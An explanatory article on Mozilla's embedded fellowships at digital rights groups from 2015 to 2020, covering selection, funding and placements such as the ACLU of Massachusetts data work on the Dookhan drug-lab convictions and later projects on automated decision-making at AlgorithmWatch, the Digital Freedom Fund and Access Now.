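# Mozilla Fellows inside digital rights groups: how the host-organization model worked and what it achieved

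## How did Mozilla place fellows in host organizations, and which groups took part?

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, pays technologists, researchers and activists to work for about a year or more on problems of the internet and, more recently, of artificial intelligence. Some of these Mozilla Fellows work independently. Others, called embedded fellows, work at a host organization but are paid by Mozilla and its partners. The hosts are civil society groups such as Amnesty International and the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The arrangement began in 2015 with the Open Web Fellows, a programme that Mozilla ran with the Ford Foundation, an American grant-maker concerned with inequality and social justice.

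A placement is supposed to raise the host's technical capacity, meaning its ability to understand, build, test or challenge technology with its own people and tools. A legal charity with this capacity can test a piece of software and tell its lawyers what it does, rather than taking the vendor's word or finding an outside expert for each case.

One use for that ability is algorithmic accountability, which means finding out how automated decisions affect people and making those who build or use the systems answer for them. Automated decisions include those that software makes alone and those where it only supports the official or manager who decides. In Mozilla's *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20*, Access Now, a digital rights group that was looking for a fellow in 2019, said it was worried about bias in hiring and finance and wanted people to be able to understand and contest decisions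 informed by automated systems. The early calls for Open Web Fellows were about privacy, surveillance and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). Mozilla made automated decisions the guiding theme only for the 2019–20 cohort.

### A shortage of technologists

Ford and the MacArthur Foundation had already commissioned Freedman Consulting's *A Future of Failure?*, which drew on interviews with dozens of people in government, advocacy, universities, business and philanthropy. Nextgov's *Government's IT Skills Shortage Points to a Future of Failure* (2013) covered the findings on public agencies when the report came out that December. The report found a similar shortage in civil society. One advocate told the consultants that the field had "far more policy experts and far fewer technology experts", and that the advocate's own organization wanted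 an engineer but could not afford one. Another said that in disputes over net neutrality or radio spectrum, industry would respond to a proposal by saying that the group had no engineers and did not know what it was talking about. National Science Foundation figures for 2008 showed that 70 per cent of people with computing or mathematics degrees worked for companies and 5 per cent for nonprofits.

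This evidence is suggestive, not strong. The interviewees spoke anonymously, some worked for groups that stood to gain from new money for technologists, and the 5 per cent figure covers nonprofits of every kind, not just rights groups. Some interviewees also thought the shortage of technologists was only part of the problem, because organizations that did have them tended to isolate them and treat technology as a support service. A fellowship that adds one more technologist for ten months would not obviously solve that.

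Mozilla already had a model for the fellowships in its 2011 work with the Knight Foundation, which placed designers and technologists in newsrooms including those of the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and Al Jazeera. Byrd and Rankin (2021) recount this in *Preface*, their history of the fellowships for an evaluation that Mozilla commissioned. They write that Ford was looking for a technology company that could find people to prepare civil society groups for digital threats and opportunities. According to them, the resulting programme aimed to pair technologists with organizations so that they could share knowledge, and to invest in the technologists' careers as future leaders of the open internet movement. A fellowship could lead to a distinguished career for the fellow without changing the host organization much.

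Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation, and Mark Surman, executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, announced the programme in September 2014. In their statement for Ford, they compared technology to law and communications, two kinds of expertise that had mattered in earlier efforts to build capacity. Steer and Toomey instead drew a comparison with the ecologists the environmental movement relies on, in *Getting Internet policy right*, a *Washington Post* article published the following June.

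### Choosing the first six

Ford and Mozilla picked the hosts before they picked the fellows. According to Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, the organizers' own report on the first year, every host came from Ford's Internet Freedom portfolio except the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that works for affordable and open internet access. The organizers began with three groups, had five by the launch, and ended with six.

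The funder's own portfolio was a sensible place to run a pilot, but the groups in it were not a typical sample of rights groups. One staff member told Byrd and Rankin that Ford wanted to involve civil society partners who had nothing to do with technology, yet four of the six first hosts (APC, Free Press, the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge) already worked on internet or communications policy. One of Freedman Consulting's interviewees had described the Open Technology Institute as designed to solve the talent problem. The ACLU of Massachusetts and Amnesty had broader remits, but each already employed someone with "technology" in their job title.

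Anyone could apply for the fellowships, and by the end of December 2014 Mozilla had 553 applications from 87 countries, including 109 from the United States, 62 from Nigeria and 56 from India. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest share of any region at 28 per cent, ahead of North America at 22 per cent. A team of Mozilla staff then reviewed the applications in five rounds.

The reviewers first kept the applicants who listed protecting the open web as a primary interest. They then compared applicants' skills with the projects the six hosts had said they needed help on, which narrowed the field to 80. The hosts reviewed these applicants and together chose 25 semi-finalists, looking for people who could contribute technically and who shared their values. Each semi-finalist had one interview with Mozilla alone and another with Mozilla and the host, so that host and candidate could assess each other.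 Finally, Mozilla considered the interview notes, the hosts' opinions, and how the fellows would work as a group, and made six offers. About one in 92 applicants got a place.

| Fellow | Host organization | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paola Villarreal | ACLU of Massachusetts | Self-taught systems programmer who had worked with Mexico City's government |
| Tim Sammut | Amnesty International | Network security engineer from the corporate sector |
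| Andrea Del Rio | Association for Progressive Communications | Software developer who taught programming to young women in Lima |
| Drew Wilson | Free Press | Developer and organizer, formerly technical lead at advocacy groups |
| Gem Barrett | Open Technology Institute | Web and iOS developer |
| Tennyson Holloway | Public Knowledge | Mathematics student and radio engineer |

Byrd and Rankin describe the programme's recruits as mid-level and senior technologists. That fits Sammut and Villarreal better than it fits Holloway, who was still at university. The launch statement had asked for "emerging leaders".

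### Pay, direction and support

Each fellow received $60,000 over ten months, in monthly instalments, and had to pay their own tax on it because neither Mozilla nor the host employed them. Mozilla knew it could not match a technology company's salary, so it tried to make the package competitive with supplements for housing ($5,000 to $10,000), relocation ($2,000 to $6,000), health insurance ($3,500 to $7,000) and childcare ($5,600 to $13,600). It also offered up to $3,500 for research and equipment, travel allowances and help with visas. A fellow who received every supplement at the top rate would have had about $100,000 before travel. The next year, the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *2016 Citizen Lab Fellowship Opportunities* advertised the same $60,000, in ten instalments, for fellows at the Toronto research group Citizen Lab.

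Figures Mozilla supplied for the 2021 evaluation put the average stipend and supplements at $117,000 for fellowships ending in 2019. That average covers Mozilla's fellowships in general, some of which ran for two years or longer, and the $60,000 excludes supplements, so the difference doesn't show that the cost of a placement nearly doubled. Neither figure includes the time the host's staff spent on the fellow.

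Ford and Mozilla jointly paid for the embedded fellows, and the host paid no salary. Hosts proposed projects, but Mozilla also wanted fellows who would think up their own and write code "without explicit direction". In a later overview of its grant-making, Mozilla likewise described fellowships as putting the person before the project, and awards, its other kind of grant, as putting the project first.

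Hosts varied in how much they planned in advance. New America's *With Mozilla-Ford Open Web Fellow and New Team Members, OTI Doubles Down* (2014) shows that the Open Technology Institute had two projects ready for its fellow nine months before the fellow arrived. They were M-Lab, a platform for measuring network performance, and a toolkit to standardize the reports in which internet companies disclose government demands for data. The institute had also named the data analyst who would work with the fellow. Creative Commons' *CC Will Host 2018-19 Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellow* (2018) is a more open-ended advertisement. The copyright-licensing organization suggested an educational programme on copyright reform, better digital campaigns and a survey of its research needs, and invited other ideas. It listed communications and community organizing among the useful kinds of experience. None of its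 three suggestions involved testing software, so a placement did not always add technical capacity in the narrow sense.

Hosts mainly gave fellows a mentor, contacts, and colleagues who knew the law and the politics. For 2019–20, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of civil rights groups, offered a place in its policy team and the chance to learn how EU law-making works, while Access Now promised to prepare its fellow to represent it at international meetings. In 2016, according to Opportunities for Africans, hosts also paid for any extra travel they required, and fellows normally lived in the host's town. By the 2020 call, fellows no longer had to live there. Mozilla's *Fellowships host organization FAQ* for that call told prospective hosts that many fellows worked remotely or came to the office only occasionally, and that Mozilla would not pay for relocation.

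Besides contributing money, Mozilla brought the fellows together as a cohort. The first six met in Washington in June 2015 for press and campaign training and introductions to officials and advocates. They met again in New York in October and at MozFest, Mozilla's annual festival in London, in November. Some spent a working week in San Francisco in December, and all met there in March 2016 before presenting their results at Ford's headquarters in May. Mozilla also required them to work in the open by blogging about their progress and publishing code on GitHub, where other activists could copy and adapt it. This is useful to rights groups because a tool built with one host's staff time can serve others too.

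### From six hosts to 36

None of the first six groups hosted again in the following three cohorts. Mozilla's *Announcing the 2016 Open Web Fellows Program Host Organizations* listed eight new hosts: Citizen Lab, EDRi, Privacy International in London, Derechos Digitales in Santiago, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi, and the American groups ColorOfChange, Data & Society and the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Their requests were more varied than the first year's. EDRi suggested an app that would explain data collection to the public, and CIPIT suggested tools for monitoring elections.

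Mozilla chose the eleven fellows in the third cohort from close to 300 applicants and placed them at four returning and seven new hosts, including Human Rights Watch and the Brooklyn Public Library (Mozilla, 2017). It then opened host applications to any organization that had a reputation for influencing internet policy and wanted to bring technologists into its field (Mozilla, *Host an Open Internet Activist*, 2018). Mozilla selected eleven hosts for 2018–19.

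| Cohort | Hosts | New hosts | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 2017–18 | 11 | 7 | 21 |
| 2018–19 | 11 | 8 | 29 |

The list of host organizations grew mainly because Mozilla kept choosing new hosts, and less because it placed more fellows each year. Of the 29 groups in the first four cohorts, 23 hosted only one fellow, in a single cohort. Derechos Digitales was the main exception, hosting in every round from 2016 to 2019. This approach let many organizations try having an in-house technologist, but gave few of them a second year to build on the first.

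Seven later additions, among them Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the Digital Freedom Fund, bring the total to 36. The list that Mozilla published with the 2021 evaluation has 35 organizations on the Open Web track. It omits MPower Change, an advocacy group that hosted Nasma Ahmed in 2017, and wrongly places CIPIT in Chicago instead of Nairobi. With CIPIT's location corrected, 19 of the 35 had their headquarters in the United States, nine in Europe, one in Canada, and six in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. By contrast, more than a quarter of the first pool of applicants came from Sub-Saharan Africa. A later programme, the Tech + Society Fellowship, aimed in 2020 to work with groups outside North America and Europe.

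### Independent fellows, and the case of the EFF

Many Mozilla Fellows never had a host, so a fellow's achievement is not necessarily an achievement of the host-organization model. In June 2017 Mozilla started a Tech Policy Fellowship for people with deep experience of government. Mozilla's *Increasing Momentum Around Tech Policy* said they would spend a year "working independently". Mozilla also had science fellows, who stayed at the research institutions where they already worked. By 2018 Mozilla was announcing the different kinds of fellows together, and eleven of the 25 new fellows it introduced that year were Ford-Mozilla fellows with hosts. Mozilla (2019) kept the division in its next call, under which "open web activists" would embed at civil society organizations, while policy professionals and scientists formed two separate groups. The division was not absolute, since the evaluation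 lists one host on the policy track, the Panoptykon Foundation in Warsaw.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco digital rights group, was very probably not a host, although people sometimes name it as one. It is missing from the evaluation's list, but that is weak evidence because the list also omits MPower Change. The cohort announcements are better evidence, since together they name every host from 2015 to 2018–19 and do not include the EFF. The conclusion for 2019–20 depends more on the evaluation's list, so a placement that year is very unlikely but not ruled out.

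Two connections between the EFF and the fellowship may explain the confusion. Some of the first fellows visited the EFF during their week in San Francisco in December 2015. And Camille Fischer, one of the first ten policy fellows, joined the EFF after completing the Mozilla fellowship, according to Mozilla's *Plugging in on Policy* (2017). Fischer's post there was also a fellowship, on free speech and government transparency, so the two are easy to confuse. The EFF was also an unlikely candidate for this kind of help, because it was one of the few groups named when Freedman Consulting asked in 2013 which civil society groups were managing to recruit technologists.

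## What did the first fellows produce at the ACLU, Amnesty and other rights groups?

Paola Villarreal's placement at the ACLU of Massachusetts has the fullest public record of the early placements because some of her work became evidence in court. Mozilla also makes its largest claim about this placement, which it credits with helping to reverse the convictions of 22,000 people. Villarreal worked on two separate subjects there, Boston's police and a scandal at a state drug laboratory, and Mozilla's account confuses the two.

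### Data for Justice

Villarreal's main project as a fellow was Data for Justice, which was meant to give activists, organizers and journalists data they could use in local campaigns. According to Mozilla, she analysed records from the Boston Police Department and several other sources for signs of discrimination in drug enforcement and stop-and-frisk. To present the findings, she wrote the Augmented Narrative Toolkit, a data visualization framework that groups in other cities could adapt.

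The project produced an interactive map comparing police activity in white and minority neighbourhoods. Villarreal was still working on the project after she moved to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Sifting data seeking justice* (2017). Kade Crockford, who ran the technology programme at the ACLU of Massachusetts, told the newspaper that the map was valuable to advocates but incomplete. A map like this can't explain why police stop more people in some neighbourhoods than in others.

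The ACLU of Massachusetts kept the project going after Villarreal left. Its *Data shows drug policing in Massachusetts overwhelmingly targeted drug users* thanks her for helping to develop the project and invites outside analysts to contribute. Lauren Chambers later built an interactive data explorer for the organization's site. Chambers (2024) reports joining the organization as a technology fellow in 2019 and becoming its first permanent staff technologist in 2020. The organization has also published the project's datasets on GitHub, alongside newer tools such as a tracker of Boston police incidents.

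There is less evidence that the toolkit spread. In the 2021 evaluation, Mozilla says Villarreal's work "opened the door" for other ACLU chapters to plug in their own data, but it doesn't name any that did.

### The Dookhan cases

Annie Dookhan was a chemist who tested suspected drugs for Massachusetts prosecutors from 2003. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results for all of them as if she had tested each one. She also admitted to turning some negative samples positive. Her misconduct may have affected more than 40,000 cases. In 2013 she pleaded guilty to tampering with evidence and other charges.

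The ACLU of Massachusetts went to court over these cases in January 2014, well before Villarreal arrived. It wanted the state's highest court to throw out all the tainted convictions at once. In 2015 the court declined to do so "at this time" and left defendants to challenge their convictions one by one. Nobody had a complete list of those defendants. The court system and seven district attorneys, the elected local prosecutors, did not supply the necessary data until 2016, and the district attorneys' lists arrived only in May.

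In a sworn statement that June, Villarreal (2016), in *Corrected Affidavit of Paola Villarreal*, explained how she turned these lists into evidence:

1. She combined the prosecutors' lists into one, with a single row for each case. This was difficult because the offices had recorded cases differently. Essex County used a row for each charge, while Middlesex County sometimes put seven case numbers in one row. Her code found the case numbers and put most of them into a common format, giving a list of 24,483 cases.
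2. She matched 23,735 of these cases to court records, which showed the charges and outcomes.
3. With the ACLU's lawyers, she sorted outcomes into those that went against the defendant and those that did not, and sorted offences into possession, distribution and other drug crimes.
4. She then counted the cases in each category.

About 62 per cent of the cases Villarreal could classify involved a conviction or similar outcome for drug possession but none for distribution. Dookhan's cases made up 17 per cent of all Massachusetts drug cases that ended badly for the defendant between 2004 and 2010, which the ACLU publicized as one in six. In *Affidavit of Paola Villarreal* (2016), a second statement that August, she found that only 92 cases on the list no longer had a drug conviction or similar outcome in place, which left 24,391. District courts, which handle less serious crimes, had handled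 91 per cent of the cases on the original list.

Villarreal reported that some case numbers were wrong and that she could not match the juvenile cases. She also noted that she did not analyse charges unrelated to drugs, so a "possession only" case could include a conviction for something else, such as assault.

The analysis was also rushed. In the Ford Foundation's short film about the case, *Justice by the numbers*, Villarreal says cleaning the data took three weeks, including some 20-hour days, and left about ten days before the deadline. The prosecutors' lists arrived in the month of the first cohort's final presentations, so she did this work at the end of her fellowship or after it. If she had left on schedule in May, the ACLU would have lost her just as the data came in.

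### What the court did with her findings

In January 2017, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court again refused to dismiss all the cases. Instead, it gave the district attorneys 90 days to decide which convictions on their lists to drop. For every conviction they wanted to keep, they had to certify that they could prove the drug charge without Dookhan's work. They also had to pay for notifying the remaining defendants, and the court pointed out that they could reduce this cost by keeping fewer cases.

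The court cited Villarreal's findings in the part of its opinion urging prosecutors to drop large numbers of cases. The judges observed that most of the convictions seemed to be for possession alone, and in a footnote they credited her by name with the 62 per cent figure. They noted in the same footnote that a prosecutor, asked at the hearing whether most cases were for simple possession, had said he did not know. Two judges who agreed with the decision cited this footnote when they called on prosecutors to dismiss at least the possession cases in which people had already served their sentences. The one dissenting judge, who wanted to dismiss all the cases, also used her figures. In another footnote, the court attributed the count of 24,391 cases to an analyst at the state public defender's office, although the number matches the one in Villarreal's August statement.

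The district attorneys filed their decisions that April, and a single judge of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court then dismissed the cases they had chosen. The court's official announcement, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017), gives the total as 21,587.

### Where Mozilla's account goes wrong

Mozilla's figure of 22,000 is a reasonable rounding, and the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* also gives "nearly 22,000" convictions. Most of the other details in the evaluation are wrong.

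| Mozilla's account | Court records |
|---|---|
| The ACLU sued the Boston police | The case was against seven Massachusetts district attorneys |
| The ACLU used Villarreal's map of arrests | Villarreal gave the court written statements with counts and tables |
| Lawyers "commute[d]" sentences | The court cancelled convictions and dismissed the charges |
| The work helped 22,000 people | The court dismissed 21,587 cases, and some people had more than one |
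| The people were "wrongly imprisoned across the United States" | The cases were all from Massachusetts, and few if any of the defendants were still in prison over them |

The ACLU may have used the map in some other dispute with the Boston police, but that is not how these convictions were overturned. The legal error also understates how useful the outcome was, because commuting a sentence shortens it but leaves the conviction in place. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Declaratory Judgment* (2017), the convictions were "vacated and dismissed with prejudice", so prosecutors could not bring the charges again. This mattered even to people who had finished their sentences, because they could still lose a job or public housing over a drug conviction, or be deported if they were not citizens.

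Villarreal's later account also goes further than the record supports. In a 2025 interview with TecScience, a Mexican science magazine, she recalled the court saying that her analysis had convinced it to throw out 95 per cent of the convictions. The court cited her analysis when it refused to throw out all the convictions. The cases dismissed in April 2017 come to about 88.5 per cent of her list of 24,391, although the share would be higher if the list excluded people who had pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed their test results. The magazine also describes the defendants as Black and Latino, but Villarreal's statements to the court sort cases by categories such as county and offence, not by race.

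Her analysis gave the judges a fact about the cases that the prosecutor at the hearing could not supply, and it supported the argument that most of them were not worth prosecuting again. But there were other reasons for the dismissals. The prosecutors had sent about 21,000 letters informing defendants of their rights, and fewer than 1 per cent of the cases led to a request for relief, which helped persuade the court that its earlier approach wasn't working. The new deadline, the need for untainted evidence and the cost of notices also gave prosecutors reasons to drop cases. The public defenders had their own data analysts, so someone else might have produced similar numbers.

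The ACLU credited the victory to years of litigation by its Massachusetts and national organizations, the public defender's office and the law firm Fick & Marx. The Suffolk County District Attorney (2017), one of the losing parties, stressed that the court had again rejected mass dismissal and left the decisions to prosecutors. Villarreal can fairly be credited with helping to overturn the convictions, but not with being the reason the court did so.

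The approach may also have helped in another case, which the ACLU of Massachusetts and the public defenders brought over Sonja Farak, a chemist at a different state laboratory. Courts eventually dismissed more than 24,000 convictions in 16,449 cases. According to the Ford Foundation, the ACLU used similar data analysis in that litigation.

### Tim Sammut at Amnesty International

Sammut worked mainly on how human rights researchers can communicate safely. He helped Amnesty try out GlobaLeaks, an open-source platform that lets people submit sensitive information more securely. He also worked on a plan, which APC called Community Incident Response, to help human rights groups in Amnesty's network get technical assistance during digital attacks.

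Sammut's most original project was the Secure Communications Framework, a matrix for choosing how to contact people in dangerous places, based on how sensitive the information is and what threats the people involved face. For example, arranging a routine meeting might not need the same precautions as collecting testimony about torture from someone the police are watching. Sammut told Mozilla that it was for researchers who know their field and its dangers well but aren't sure which digital tools are safe. This seems more useful than a single list of recommended apps, because an app secure enough for sensitive conversations may be impractical for ordinary ones.

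It is hard to tell how much either tool achieved. In its report on the first year, Mozilla gave no results for the GlobaLeaks pilot and said Sammut was still building the framework.

Mozilla makes a bigger claim in the 2021 evaluation, which cites Amnesty as an example of a host changing its strategy. Mozilla says that Amnesty created a technology division focused on global AI issues after Sammut's placement, but does not say when or quote anyone from Amnesty about why. The evaluation refers to further detail about Sammut, but he is not among the fellows and grantees it later profiles.

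There are good reasons to doubt that the placement was the main cause. Amnesty already had a technology officer when it became a host, and Sherif Elsayed-Ali, a deputy director there, was saying that the human rights movement needed "a lot more tech talent", so Amnesty probably hosted a fellow because it was already interested in technology. Sammut's projects also dealt with secure communication rather than AI. He may well have shown colleagues what an in-house technologist could do, but Mozilla had concluded in 2016 that "organizational change isn't achieved by one outsider coming in".

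### The other placements, 2015–19

The other four members of the first cohort mostly built websites and campaign tools. Andrea Del Rio made an interactive version of APC's Feminist Principles of the Internet and rebuilt its digital security guide for human rights workers. Gem Barrett contributed to a map of internet speeds in Seattle and made a tool for writing codes of conduct for online communities. Drew Wilson built the website for a Free Press campaign on internet policy in the 2016 election. Tennyson Holloway advised the lawyers at Public Knowledge, wrote research on broadband privacy, and made a text-message service that told people how their legislators voted.

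Most information about the next three cohorts comes from Mozilla's announcements at the start of each fellowship, which describe what fellows planned to do, not necessarily what they finished. In 2016–17 Éireann Leverett, a security researcher, joined Privacy International's technology team to analyse surveillance documents and new technologies and to help with briefings and educational material. Siddharth Rao, a specialist in the security of communication protocols, went to EDRi to work on its policies on data protection, surveillance, copyright and net neutrality. Jennifer Helsby was to improve SecureDrop, a system that lets whistleblowers contact journalists anonymously, at the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

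The 2018–19 cohort included Gabriela Ivens, who had worked on preserving videos of the Syrian conflict. She went to WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. Ivens was there to study how to do this safely and what happens when technology companies take down footage that could be evidence. Mozilla also placed Selina Musuta at Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, to support its work on privacy and security. It placed Bruna Zanolli at Artigo 19 in Brazil to set up and document community-run communication networks.

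| Type of work | First cohort | Plans announced for later cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Data for Justice, GlobaLeaks pilot, vote-tracking service | Improvements to SecureDrop, community networks in Brazil |
| Research | Analysis of the Dookhan cases, broadband privacy | Surveillance technology, removal of human rights videos |
| Training and guidance | Secure Communications Framework, digital security guide | Educational material at Privacy International |
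| Advice | Technical help for Public Knowledge's lawyers | Policy work at EDRi, privacy and security at Consumer Reports |

Data for Justice has the clearest record of use after its fellow left, and the ACLU of Massachusetts was still publishing analyses on the site in 2020. In the evaluation, Mozilla also mentions a human rights social network with 10,000 users, launched by an Open Web Fellow, but names neither the fellow nor the site. It is unclear whether anyone still uses most of the other first-year tools. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks existed before the fellows worked on them, so their survival would be little evidence of what the fellowships achieved.

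Most of this work concerned security, privacy and internet access. None of the first six fellows' main projects examined an automated decision. Even the Dookhan cases, the strongest example of a fellow helping to hold the state to account, involved using data to deal with a chemist's misconduct. Ivens's work at WITNESS came closer, since platforms often use software to decide which videos to remove. So did the placement of Suchana Seth, a data scientist, at Data & Society in 2016. But the job Mozilla announced was to help technology teams make better use of anonymized data, not to investigate the decisions they made with it.

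## What did the 2019–20 fellows add to work on automated decisions?

For 2019–20, Mozilla chose ten host organizations under the theme "better machine decision making". It asked each host what it was working on, what experience it wanted in a fellow and which colleagues the fellow would work with. Mozilla published the answers for applicants, so readers can compare what each host wanted with what it got.

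The hosts interpreted the theme loosely. EDRi's request covered data protection, surveillance and censorship, but did not mention automated decisions. The Co-Creation Studio at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies collaborative documentary and journalism, was most interested in deepfakes. Only AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, asked for help building a tool to examine automated systems from outside.

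The last column of this table shows what each fellow planned to do, according to Mozilla's announcement of the ten placements. It does not show results.

| Host organization | What it wanted | Fellow | Planned project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | A platform where people could donate data for research | Anouk Ruhaak | Explore the creation of the platform |
| Digital Freedom Fund | A map of AI's threats to human rights and of openings for legal action | Aurum Linh | Research on harmful machine learning, and two guides |
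| Access Now | Research to support its policy positions on AI | Daniel Leufer | Resources to correct myths about AI |
| EDRi | Work on privacy, surveillance or censorship | Petra Molnar | AI, biometrics and surveillance in migration |
| DataEthics | Standards for responsible AI in particular industries | Francesco Lapenta | A guide to AI in financial technology |
| Consumers International | A framework for making consumer AI accountable | Harriet Kingaby | Unintended effects of AI in advertising |
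| Derechos Digitales | Projects on automated decisions, algorithmic discrimination or censorship | Narrira Lemos de Souza | Misinformation and online targeting in Latin America |
| WITNESS | Work on threats to free expression, including automated moderation | Leil Zahra Mortada | Removal of online content in North Africa and West Asia |
| Anti-Defamation League | Research or tools on online radicalization and harassment | Emmi Bevensee | Open-source tools against fascism and disinformation |
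| MIT Co-Creation Studio | A technologist for its projects on AI and deepfakes | Amelia Winger-Bearskin | A rubric for the ethics of software projects |

Most of the fellows planned to do research, write guidance or work on policy. None of the fellows' plans named an automated system to test.

### Data donation at AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch wanted to study systems that companies keep closed. YouTube, for example, shows each user a different selection of videos, and outsiders cannot inspect the software that chooses them. Data donation lets researchers study such systems without access to the software. Volunteers hand over data from their own accounts, such as which videos they have watched, which channels they follow and what the site recommended. Researchers then combine the data and look for links between users' behaviour and the recommendations they get.

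The method can show what a system did to the people who took part, but not why the company designed it that way. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so a pattern in their data may not hold for everyone.

AlgorithmWatch had already used data donation before Ruhaak's fellowship, in a 2018 project called OpenSchufa, according to DataSkop, the website of the platform the group later built. It wanted its fellow to help with a general service that other researchers and campaign groups could also use. The group planned to collect the data through a browser plugin, let users control which projects received their data, and set up a governance structure to keep the data safe. It asked for experience in web development and project management.

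Ruhaak, a former software developer and data journalist, contributed mainly to work on governance. *Data Trusts* (Ruhaak, 2019) proposed that people could place their data, or their rights over it, with a trustee. The trustee would decide who could use the data and for what purpose, and could cut off anyone who broke the terms. It would have a legal duty to look after the beneficiaries' interests and could not have a profit motive. Ruhaak compared the trust to a trade union, because a company can ignore one person who deletes an app more easily than a trustee who controls many people's data.

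She chose AlgorithmWatch's planned platform as one of two test cases; the other was CoverUS, an American health start-up. For the platform, she asked whether the donated data could sit in a trust, who would be the trustee, and who should have access.

It was not clear whether German law would allow a data trust. AlgorithmWatch's *Data Trusts* (2020) explains that nobody had yet set one up in Germany, so the group and Ruhaak drew up questions for a lawyer, with support from the ZEIT Foundation. The resulting opinion, *Die Vereinbarkeit von Data Trusts mit der Datenschutzgrundverordnung (DSGVO)* (Funke, 2020), examined whether data trusts were compatible with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and what would have to change if they were not. Ruhaak published her own report on data trusts in Germany a month later. AlgorithmWatch said it would use the opinion to work out whether it could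 establish a trust within DataSkop.

AlgorithmWatch got its platform, but as a desktop application rather than a browser plugin. AlgorithmWatch's *DataSkop* describes a three-year project with universities and media educators, funded by Germany's research ministry. Volunteers donated YouTube data for six weeks in 2021, before the German federal election, and a second collection in 2023 covered TikTok. The platform was also meant to become the shared service AlgorithmWatch had asked for. FH Potsdam, the university that designed its visualizations, said other researchers, campaign groups and newsrooms would be able to use it from mid-2022.

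The documented link between the fellowship and the platform is that Ruhaak helped commission legal advice, which AlgorithmWatch intended to use when deciding how to govern the platform. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor DataSkop mentions Ruhaak, Mozilla's fellowship or a data trust in its general descriptions of the platform, so it would be wrong to count the YouTube and TikTok studies as results of the fellowship.

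AlgorithmWatch therefore gained two publications, which are still on its website. It also kept Ruhaak for a while as a research fellow, according to its page *Anouk Ruhaak*. But the idea of data trusts does not seem to have spread far within the organization. AlgorithmWatch has tagged only two items "data trusts", and Ruhaak wrote both.

### Litigation at the Digital Freedom Fund

The Digital Freedom Fund, also in Berlin, funds and supports strategic litigation on digital rights in Europe, meaning court cases chosen to change law or practice beyond the parties involved. Jansen Reventlow (2019), who directed the fund, explains in *Lowering the threshold for strategic litigation on AI and human rights* why it wanted a technologist. Forty-eight organizations came to its 2019 strategy meeting and debated AI at length, but few cases were reaching the courts. Many litigators struggled to work out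 which issues to sue over and where to begin.

An example from an article that Jonathan McCully, the fund's legal adviser, wrote for Mozilla helps show the difficulty. A company took someone to court in Amsterdam over a debt of €0.05. The court inferred that an automated system had processed the claim. It rejected the claim and warned the company to put some human control in place before issuing a summons. A lawyer who saw only the summons might have treated this as an ordinary debt case, and an engineer who noticed the fault in the system might not have known that anyone could go to court over it.

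The fund had asked for someone to work with McCully on mapping the most urgent threats and the most promising opportunities for action, followed by training sessions for litigators. Linh, a technologist and product developer, began working with McCully in October 2019, and Mozilla made McCully a fellow as well.

By then, however, the two were planning guides instead of a map. One would explain litigation to technologists, who might be the first to notice a harmful system. The other was for lawyers in fields such as employment and immigration, whose clients might have been harmed by one. They surveyed both groups about what to include and showed a prototype to lawyers, technologists and activists at the fund's 2020 strategy meeting.

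Jansen Reventlow had expected the guides in the second half of 2020, but they appeared in January 2021 as a website. McCully (2021), in *Atlas Lab*, describes the site as a library of explanatory articles with a small database of court decisions. According to Mozilla, the topics include machine learning, data cleaning, legal strategy and how to build an evidence base.

Atlas Lab delivered what was promised in the two guides, but it only partly met the original request, because a lawyer can't use a general explanation of machine learning to decide which system to challenge first. The summaries of past decisions probably came closest to helping with that choice, since they showed what kinds of claim had already reached a court. McCully acknowledged that the site was "in no way complete".

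The fund gained a publication and a legal adviser who had spent more than a year working through these problems with a technologist. The technologist, Linh, did not stay with the fund, and went on to an unconnected project, a series of events with people affected by automated decisions in criminal justice, immigration and child welfare.

The Digital Freedom Fund still involves technologists in its work. Its *Strategic Litigation Toolkit* (2022) describes embedding them in a legal team as "often essential". In June 2025 the fund launched a group for people preparing cases about AI, and its members include technologists, according to the fund's *6 Insights from the AI Hub's First 6 Months*.

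This is weak evidence that the fellowship had a lasting effect, because the fund already wanted lawyers and technologists to work together before Linh arrived. The Digital Freedom Fund's *AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub*, which sets out the new group's aims and methods, does not mention Atlas Lab.

### AI Myths at Access Now

Access Now asked for a fellow whose research would sharpen its positions on AI, mainly in EU policy. It hoped for someone with the technical expertise to analyse automated content moderation, which is platforms' use of software to find and remove posts. It chose Leufer, a philosopher and policy analyst, whose project was more about how people talk about AI than how particular systems work.

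The idea came from a session at RightsCon, Access Now's annual conference, in Tunis in 2019. People from civil society, government, universities and business discussed how to coordinate their work on AI and agreed that they all spent too much time correcting the same misconceptions. Leufer, who was applying for the fellowship at the time, built his proposal around this problem.

AI Myths' *The project* describes how Leufer chose the topics. The group in Tunis drew up a first list, and he then sent out a survey in which people could rank the myths and add their own. He used the results and further consultations to settle on eight, including the beliefs that AI can solve any problem, that it can be objective, that it can't be regulated and that ethics guidelines are enough to control it. Experts contributed research material, and two students from a Harvard Law School clinic worked on the site,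 which went online at RightsCon in 2020.

This was a sensible way to find out what campaigners wanted help with, but it could not show which misconceptions do the most damage or whether reading the site corrects them.

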